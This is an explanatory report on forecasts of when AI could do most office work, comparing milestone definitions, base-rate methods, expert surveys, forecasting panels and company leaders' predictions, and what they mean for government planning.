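# Estimating when AI could replace most office work, and using the estimate in policy decisions

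## What is being forecast and how to read a forecast

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) and office work estimate when AI could do most of what people now do at a computer, such as drafting, analysis, programming, bookkeeping and correspondence. Academics, forecasting groups and AI companies publish estimates that differ by decades. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, gave even odds that remote work would be fully automated by 2045. The philosopher Toby Ord treats this as a good example of a long forecast in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought. At the short end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November 2026 post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

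A government has to act before that disagreement is resolved. A finance ministry that sets its budget and hiring plans this winter will be committed to them until about the end of 2028. A retraining programme or a change to payroll taxes that begins now will have most of its effect around 2031, and a new school curriculum or a reform of public pensions will affect the labour market in 2036 or later. If Erdil's date is right, people could still be doing most office work throughout all of these periods, but if the November forecast is right, AI could replace most of that work before even the two-year budget ends.

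The system behind a product such as ChatGPT is a model, a program that acquires its abilities by training on very large amounts of text and other data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An agent is a model that can use tools (a browser, files, a code editor) to carry out tasks with many steps and little human direction. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A high score does not always mean that a model can do a real job well. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which relies heavily on one benchmark, acknowledges that benchmarks are only a proxy for real-world ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI with the full breadth of human mental ability, though definitions vary.

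### Capability and deployment

The capability milestone is the date when AI can match a competent employee, at no greater cost, on most tasks that people now do at a computer. The deployment milestone is the date when AI is doing most of that work. It comes later, and how much later depends on employers, regulators and customers as well as on the AI.

Suppose a model can assess tax returns as accurately as a trained official. The tax office still has to buy the system, connect it to old databases, rewrite its procedures, establish who is responsible for a wrong assessment, perhaps obtain new legal powers, and decide what happens to the staff. A forecaster who studies models may have good grounds for estimating when a model will reach that accuracy, but no special knowledge of when the tax office will start using it.

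The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) divides the development and adoption of AI into three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Next, firms integrate it into widely used products and workflows. Finally, it begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets or security. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

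The length of the gap between capability and deployment is disputed. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. That delay, from first adoption to visible results, is slightly different from the gap between capability and deployment, but it shows how slowly organisations reorganise around a new technology. In support of a shorter gap, Sarma and colleagues point out that software spreads through the cloud almost immediately, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. If the capability date is 2030, a two-year gap puts the deployment milestone in 2032, while a three-decade gap puts it in 2060.

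The two processes can also overlap. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts capability and diffusion separately, and expects superhuman AI to arrive before AI of roughly human ability has finished spreading through the economy. Employers would then still be installing the human-level systems when much stronger ones appeared, and a deployment forecast based on the weaker systems would be out of date before its target date.

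### Definitions in use

Almost no published forecast uses the exact words "most office work." Forecasters have chosen their own milestones, so a reader has to work out how each one relates to office work. The choice of milestone affects policy as well as dates. In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

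One common milestone is the year in which AI could replace 99 percent of current fully remote jobs. In 2023, Erdil and two other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, each gave a probability distribution for when AI would reach it. The milestone leaves out office jobs with any in-person duties, but it is much stricter than "most office work" because AI must be able to fully replace workers in nearly every remote occupation. To replace an accountant, for example, AI would have to handle unusual cases, calls from angry clients and the rest of the job, as well as the tasks that make up most of the work.

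*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, collected answers from 2,778 of them in late 2023 and used two other milestones. High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when the same holds for every occupation. Both milestones include physical work, so a forecaster who expects excellent office software soon but clumsy robots for decades could consistently give a late date for either. Both also concern only capability. Respondents read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and the second milestone requires only that suitable machines could be built.

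The survey's even-odds dates were 2047 for the first description and 2116 for the second, although the two sound nearly equivalent. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know its cause. Respondents may have thought of physical labour only when the wording mentioned occupations, or naming particular jobs first may have changed their general expectations. Some may have answered about adoption despite the instruction, a mistake RAND's summary also makes when it describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. A date for "high-level machine intelligence" is also of little use without the wording, because the term's meaning has changed. In older surveys it meant AI able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is far closer to the capability milestone than to the "every task" version.

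Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is the AI Futures Project's term for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It excludes physical work but sets a higher standard, comparing AI with the best people in each field rather than with a competent employee. An AI that wrote contracts only as well as an ordinary solicitor would count towards the capability milestone but fall short of TED-AI.

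*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveys a standing panel of experts and of forecasters with strong track records. Its definition of AGI is the most exact of the five. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. An AI that met the performance standard at four times the cost of an employee would satisfy this definition but not the capability milestone.

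| Milestone | Standard of performance | Breadth | Cost condition | Compared with "most office work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability milestone | Competent employee | Most tasks at a computer | No more than a person | The reference point |
| 99% of fully remote jobs | Good enough to replace the worker | Nearly all current remote jobs | None stated | Stricter on breadth |
| High-level machine intelligence (2023 wording) | Better than human workers | Every task, physical work included | Cheaper than a person | Stricter on breadth, quality and cost |
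| Full automation of labour | Better than human workers | Every occupation, physical work included | Cheaper than a person | Stricter on breadth, quality and cost |
| TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None stated | Stricter on breadth and quality |
| AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Up to five times human cost | Stricter on breadth and quality, looser on cost |

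Each of the five is harder to reach than "most office work" in at least one important way, so a forecaster's date for any of them should usually be later than their date for the capability milestone. The exception is cost, because if the first systems that can do the work are very expensive to run, TED-AI could exist for some time before AI could do most office work more cheaply than people.

A few sources forecast transformative AI instead, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the largest past technological shifts. The threshold varies by author. Some forecasters use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ord means AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

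None of these thresholds will be sharp. Ord's essay for Forethought compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers on the plain can plan for entering it, but once they are in the mist they may argue about whether they are inside yet. A commentary in *Nature* in February 2026 already argued that current AI qualified as AGI. An official should expect the same dispute over the capability milestone, and should not plan on anyone announcing the day it is reached.

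### Reading a distribution

A careful forecaster gives a timeline as a probability distribution over the date of a stated milestone, spreading their confidence over many possible years rather than naming one. The mode is the most likely year, where the distribution peaks. The cumulative probability for a date is the chance that the milestone has been reached by then, and the median is the date at which it reaches 50 percent. An 80% interval usually runs from the date with 10 percent cumulative probability to the date with 90 percent, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the milestone is reached outside that interval or not at all.

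Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a reputation for short timelines. His distribution for TED-AI, as Ord described it in March 2026, peaked in 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27 percent because most of the probability lay in the long tail after the peak. The median was 2030, and the 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential term, and adding up the shares gives the cumulative figures.

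| Period | Chance that TED-AI arrives in it | Cumulative probability at its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The term after, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later, or never | 24% | – |

In March 2026 the median of Kokotajlo's forecast was about four years away, so someone could have summarized it as "four years". Ord objects that almost everyone would take that to mean "between three and five years". That window fell entirely within the next presidential term, and Kokotajlo gave that whole term only a 35 percent chance, so by his own estimate this reading would be wrong about two times in three. The summary would also leave out the 10 percent chance of arrival within about a year and the 10 percent chance of a wait of more than 25 years, the cases in which a plan built around 2030 does worst.

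If TED-AI had not arrived by January 2029, that would not refute Kokotajlo's forecast, which gave that outcome a 72 percent chance. The forecast gave a 35 percent chance that TED-AI would arrive in the following four-year term. Someone who had learned nothing else in the meantime would divide that 35 percent by 72 percent, raising the chance to about 49 percent. On this forecast, ignoring the possibility of TED-AI in those four years would then be riskier than before, although newspapers would probably report that the prediction had failed.

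Something similar has already happened. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists press reports that compared the group's old mode with the newer output of its model when every input is set to its median value. That output can differ noticeably from the median of the full distribution. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, but this was not the delay the headlines reported. The same post gives his earlier medians as roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, and 2027 from late 2022. The earliest of these are reconstructed from looser statements. Even so, they show that a well-informed person's median can move by decades in a few years, and in both directions.

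The long right-hand tail is typical of these forecasts. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, published a distribution for the full automation of coding at an AI company, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile, but more than fifty years before the 90th. The milestone cannot arrive in the past, but a shortage of chips, money or data, or an unidentified flaw in present methods, could delay it for a long time.

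Some forecasts depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat them. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 as the year in which most panellists would agree that AGI exists, assuming they agree at some point before 2100. The experts put the chance of such agreement before 2100 at 80 percent. Half of 80 is 40, so the panel's answers imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050, and an even chance only in the later 2050s. These estimates are rough because they come from multiplying medians from separate questions.

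Kokotajlo's March figures are an example of how to read a forecast, but they no longer represent his view. In the spring, his median for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. Kokotajlo also co-wrote the November forecast of 35 to 65 percent before 2028.

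### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

A home fire insurer can use decades of claims to estimate quite closely what share of houses will burn in a year, though it does not know which ones. It sells enough policies for gains on some to balance losses on others. Rivals with similar records set similar prices. This is ordinary risk, where the outcome is unknown but people agree on the odds.

The date of the capability milestone is a case of deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. The milestone will be reached at most once, so forecasters have no earlier arrivals to count and no pool of similar cases over which errors could cancel out. Sarma and colleagues add that the field lacks resolved forecasts that would show whose methods work, and that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data,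 often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition.

A dispute from November 2026 illustrates disagreement over the model. Lifland and colleagues took a new estimate that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that TED-AI could well follow in 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, started from the same estimate but objected that it covers only the automation of AI research. AI that excels at AI research might not soon excel at everything else, and people with long timelines tend to think that this second step needs data from other fields, which takes time to collect. A more precise measurement of the speed-up would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the speed-up implies.

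Ord responds to such disagreement by holding a broad distribution. He argues that a narrow one requires near-certainty that many equally informed people are mistaken. His own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. This seems reasonable, but it does not turn the problem back into ordinary risk, because the width of the distribution is one person's judgement. No table of past claims could show that an official who preferred a median of 2030 or 2050 was wrong.

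The lack of agreed odds does not entitle a government to choose the date it likes best. Ord illustrates this mistake with a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it will not erupt.

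## Historical base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, calculated before considering the details of the present one. The mayor of a town below a volcano could start from how often it has erupted. AI that can do most office work has no past arrivals to count, but an estimate can start from how long researchers have tried to build it. Most accounts date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and a machine with general human ability has been one of its central aims ever since. By December 2026, researchers had worked for 70 years without reaching the capability milestone.

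### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely someone should think it is that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same chance of success, p, and assumed that before the first trial, p was equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

The same reasoning works for a run of failures. Count each calendar year since 1956 as one attempt to reach the milestone. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p from 0 to 1. For n + k failures in a row, the average is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), the chance that the next k attempts fail given that the first n did. The chance of success within those k years is therefore k/(n + k + 1).

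With n = 70, the formula becomes k/(71 + k), which gives 2.7 percent (2/73) for the next two years, 6.6 percent (5/76) for the next five, and 12.3 percent (10/81) for the next ten.

These figures depend on when the count begins. The start dates below come from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The percentages apply Laplace's rule from December 2026.

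| Start of the count | Reason for choosing it | Two years | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers begin trying to represent reasoning as symbols | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 2.4% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| 1956 | AI becomes a research field | 2.7% | 6.6% | 12.3% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable | 6.9% | 15.6% | 27.0% |

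Someone who thinks researchers had no real chance until computers approached the power of a brain should ignore the failures of the 1960s and start in 2000, which more than doubles each figure. Starting in 1650 gives early years too much weight, because a year in which a few philosophers thought about logic counts as much as a year of modern research. Davidson corrects for this by giving early years less weight, in line with population, economic growth or technological progress. With this weighting, even a count from 5000 BC includes only about 140 to 220 trials before 1956.

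### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that its initial probability is too high. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research takes would have put both far lower. The high initial probability also keeps the rule's estimate too high after decades of failure.

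He therefore replaces the 50 percent with a lower probability of success on the first trial, 1/N. In the simplest version, after n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n), and the chance within the next k years is k/(N + n + k − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. Davidson calls the results semi-informative priors. A prior is the probability someone holds before looking at the evidence in question.

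To choose N, Davidson compares AGI with other projects. Eleven successful scientific and technological efforts took a median of 75 years, but that sample leaves out failures. If history contains two changes as large as AGI would bring, the annual chance of AGI should be below about 1 in 130. Mathematicians resolved about 1 in 170 notable conjectures each year. Davidson considers all these arguments fairly weak and settles on 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1000 to 1/100. Starting from December 2026, 1/300 gives a 0.5 percent chance of AGI within two years, 1.3 percent within five and 2.6 percent within ten, about a fifth of Laplace's figures.

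Counting each calendar year as a trial doesn't account for how much effort goes into it. Davidson also tried counting each 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. He estimated that this total was growing by about 11 percent a year, against 4.3 percent for American research as a whole, so each calendar year contained more trials than usual.

A third version counts each 1 percent increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. On Davidson's assumptions, that computing power grew by almost 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020 and would grow by another three to six by 2036. If every factor of ten is equally promising and the starting odds are generous, the chance of success between 2020 and 2036 is roughly that period's share of all the growth since 1956, or about 16 percent for the slower growth and 26 percent for the faster. Less generous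 starting odds lower these figures, and a later start date raises them.

His 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 were as follows.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

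Davidson combined the three, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and reached a central estimate of an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent for 2036. His central estimate for 2036 fell to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by 2025, and this figure is the closest to a ten-year forecast made today. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost, so the chance of AI that could replace most office work should be higher. The method can't be used to estimate how much higher, because the judgements behind N are too rough to reflect a modest change in the definition.

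A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an online guide to the method, objected that there is no clear "first trial" at building AGI and called the approach useless. Davidson admits that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. He tested an alternative model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, which makes success in the early years very unlikely. After about 50 years, its annual chance of success was within a factor of two of the simple model's. This result answers the complaint about the early years, but neither model uses evidence of how many steps remain.

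The larger weakness is that the rate itself can change. The historical rate implies that about 1 in 170 open conjectures is solved each year. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved within a few months of 2026. On November 20, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The two sets of problems differ, so the rates are not strictly comparable. But the old rate described mathematicians working without such tools, and a longer record of their work would not have shown how quickly problems would be solved with them. If AI is now speeding up AI research as well, the years since 1956 may be a similarly poor guide to the next ten.

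### The record of past predictions

The best-known study of past forecasts is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human mental ability. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 34 percent gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, compared with 39 percent of the 33 labelled as non-expert. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts.

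That conclusion rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date, in which "expert authority" meant expert judgement given without reasons. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake. Even with correct labels, their comparison would have shown only whether the two groups named similar dates, because most of those dates were still in the future and nobody could check them.

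Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by type of forecaster. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers. Half the predictions from people who were neither researchers nor futurists lay more than 75 years ahead. Each group is very small. Only two findings from the original study still hold. Predictions vary widely, with gaps of fifty years between experts, and forecasters in most groups tend to name a date 10 to 25 years away.

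The predictions in the database are also unrepresentative. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the history for Open Philanthropy and found that about 70 percent of the individual forecasts came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Less famous forecasts were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42 percent expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years. Some of the famous quotations are also doubtful. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it.

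Some early forecasts were nonetheless too optimistic. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems around 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate to about 1994. These errors do not by themselves show that forecasts of AI by 2030 will fail in the same way.

But until the milestone arrives, the only dated predictions that can be proven wrong are those that were too early. The list of failed predictions would therefore contain only early ones even if forecasters as a group had no bias. The list also adds little to Laplace's rule, which already accounts for the milestone not arriving in 1978 or 1994.

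The old joke that AI is always twenty years away is not much help either. A 2012 forecast of "15 to 25 years" meant 2027 to 2037, and those years have not passed. The expected date has also moved closer since then. Sarma and colleagues found that estimates from expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power all moved earlier over about five years.

Tasks that AI has already mastered are a fairer test, because forecasts for them can miss in either direction. *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in Asterisk, compares forecast dates with actual ones. AI could write simple Python programs in 2021, five years earlier than forecast, and answer open-ended factual questions in 2022, four years earlier than forecast. But it had not yet learned to fold laundry as well as the best humans, which was forecast for 2021. The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that the progress of language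 models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. An earlier analysis of 64 AI questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, summarised in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had instead expected progress too soon.

A better reason to doubt a forecast is a flaw in its argument. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus examined the AI techniques of the day and criticised them, and Muehlhauser judges that he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. A sceptic today would need to examine current systems, since Dreyfus was writing about different ones.

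The record of long-range forecasting justifies wide error margins. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, most old long-range forecasts are too vague to score or come without a stated level of confidence. So we have no good measure of how reliable ten-year forecasts are on any subject, and AI is unlikely to be one of the easier subjects to forecast.

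### From working product to wide use

The spread of earlier general-purpose technologies provides base rates for the deployment milestone. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. According to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

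Computers took about as long, counting from the first commercial machines. The US Census Bureau received its first UNIVAC in 1951. The bureau's surveys show that about a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and just under half in 1993. The 1993 figure comes 42 years after the UNIVAC, but only 12 years after IBM launched its personal computer in 1981.

The shorter gap is probably the closer comparison, because AI that reaches the capability milestone will already be competent and affordable. The UNIVAC was far too expensive and limited for most of the offices that later used computers, and much of the four decades went into making computers cheap and useful enough. But the deployment milestone is a larger change than the 1993 figure measures, because that figure includes clerks who typed letters on a computer and still did the whole job.

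If the capability milestone came in 2027, even a 12-year gap would put the deployment milestone in 2039. To reach deployment by December 2036, AI would have to spread faster than factory electricity or office computers did. Current adoption data can help test whether it is spreading that fast.

### How far evidence must move the estimate

The lower the base rate, the stronger the direct evidence must be to justify a confident forecast. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 72 chance that the capability milestone arrives within the next year. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance at 35 to 65 percent for all white-collar work before 2028. To get from 1 in 72 to 35 percent, the evidence must be about 38 times as likely if the milestone arrives within the year as if it doesn't. To get to 65 percent, it must be about 130 times as likely. Starting from Davidson's 1 in 300, the factors are about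 200 and nearly 700.

Evidence can be strong enough to outweigh a low base rate. Few houses catch fire on any given day, but a neighbour who sees flames in the window is right to call the fire brigade. Someone who confidently forecasts that AI will soon replace most office work should be able to point to similarly strong evidence, such as measurements of what AI can do at work or of how fast it is improving.

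Confident scepticism also needs support. In Davidson's simplest model, a chance of AGI within ten years below 1 percent requires a first-trial probability of about 1 in 1,000. This is equivalent to believing in 1956 that AGI would more likely than not take about a thousand years. Seventy years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,070, so a sceptic needs some other reason to think the problem is that hard.

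## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and statements by company leaders

Base rates leave out what people know about current AI systems. The simplest way to include that knowledge is to ask for a date from people who build the systems, study them or have a good forecasting record. Recent answers range from 2027 to the 22nd century, partly because they concern different milestones.

### The survey of AI researchers

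The survey dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour are now three years old. Grace and colleagues collected them in autumn 2023 from researchers who had published in the previous year in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 percent of those contacted took part. In the 2025 peer-reviewed version, they found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but researchers who expected AI to matter soon may still have been more willing to answer.

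Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half named the years by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent around 2040 for the first group and around 2057 for the second. Nobody knows which version of the question produces better forecasts, so the team gave them equal weight, which put the 50 percent point at 2047.

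Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that choosing a curve and a method of averaging also requires judgement. These choices matter most for near-term forecasts. The survey's aggregate gives a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, but about half the respondents gave no probability for any year before 2033, so their contribution to the 2027 figure comes from the shape of the fitted curve.

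Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. In the fourteen months to autumn 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were launched, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier over the same period, from 2164 to 2116. For the 32 specific tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, however, the expected date moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 of them it moved later. Part of the difference arises because a task expected within a decade cannot move 13 years closer, but respondents still seem to have changed their minds about AI in general much more than about when it would be able to do these tasks.

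They also named the occupations they thought would be among the last that AI could fully automate. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers, ahead of science, healthcare and management. Mathematics has since become one of the fields where AI has advanced fastest.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results of the newer 2024 wave of the survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". That wave is two years old, so neither it nor the earlier survey can reflect what researchers have learned from the systems of 2025 and 2026.

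### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same people new questions every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In late summer 2025, 277 of them answered the questions in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025): 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. The Institute also polls the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on world politics.

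The panel's median of 2050 for AGI comes from the April and May 2026 wave and assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. On the same assumption, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The experts gave such agreement an 80 percent chance, and multiplying by it lowers these figures to roughly 20 and 60 percent. The experts therefore put the chance of AGI within ten years of December 2026 below 20 percent. Superforecasters also gave agreement an 80 percent chance, and their median was slightly earlier, at 2047.

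Strictly speaking, these are forecasts of what most panellists will say. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it, should answer 2045. Answers to such questions are easy to misreport. Someone who expects a quarter of the panel to say that AI progress was rapid does not necessarily think rapid progress has a one-in-four chance. The Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after a blogger called titotal explained an error in how it had presented answers to one of these questions.

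The panel now expects larger effects than it did before. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among members who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

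The experts were more cautious about deployment. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to assist in 18 percent of American work hours by 2030. Assistance is much less than replacement, so the panel probably did not expect AI to be doing most office work by 2031. The Institute describes a more recent wave in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. That wave covers what would follow from slow or rapid progress by 2030, but gives no new date for AGI.

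### Metaculus and Sentinel

Anyone can submit a forecast to the site Metaculus, which combines the answers into a community estimate. In February 2026, its forecasters gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The estimate combined nearly 2,000 responses. A few years earlier, the median forecast had been about 50 years away.

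The Metaculus question requires a single system to meet four conditions. The system must pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to tell it from a human, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. It must also average 90 percent on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75 percent in every subject, and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-style programming problems at the first attempt. Assembling the model car has nothing to do with office work, and this condition could delay the date by years. But a system could meet the other three conditions and still be unable to run a payroll department for a month. The Metaculus date could therefore be earlier or later than the capability milestone.

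LEAP's definition covers every office occupation and requires a majority of a large panel to agree. This helps explain why LEAP's experts give less than a 20 percent chance by 2036, while the Metaculus crowd reaches even odds in 2033. The two groups probably also disagree about AI itself, but the published figures do not show how much.

Croxton (2026) reported in November, in *'I was seriously wrong'*, that Sentinel, a group of forecasters who monitor large-scale risks, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton linked the new forecasts to signs that AI is speeding up research. The AI Futures Project based its November forecast on similar evidence.

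### What company leaders expect

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human mental abilities. He has suggested testing for this by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Minimal AGI is Legg's term for AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. It is much closer to the capability milestone than a system that could derive general relativity, so the two forecasts are compatible.

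Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a forecast in January 2025 that can now be partly tested. He said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would possibly arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030.

Amodei's forecast has a year left to run, and it already looks good in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. According to djbinder, an Anthropic employee working with Claude models proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. But "almost all things" is a much broader claim, and many of Amodei's own employees seem to doubt that AI will reach that standard so soon. *The AI expectations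 gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Anthropic staff and American adults. Just over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030. Nearly all of them should have expected this if AI were about to surpass almost everyone at almost everything in 2027.

Some of the leaders' more specific predictions have already missed their deadlines. As of September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five predictions that had come due. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The four misses included Amodei's claim that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and the forecast by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join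 the workforce in 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site collects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

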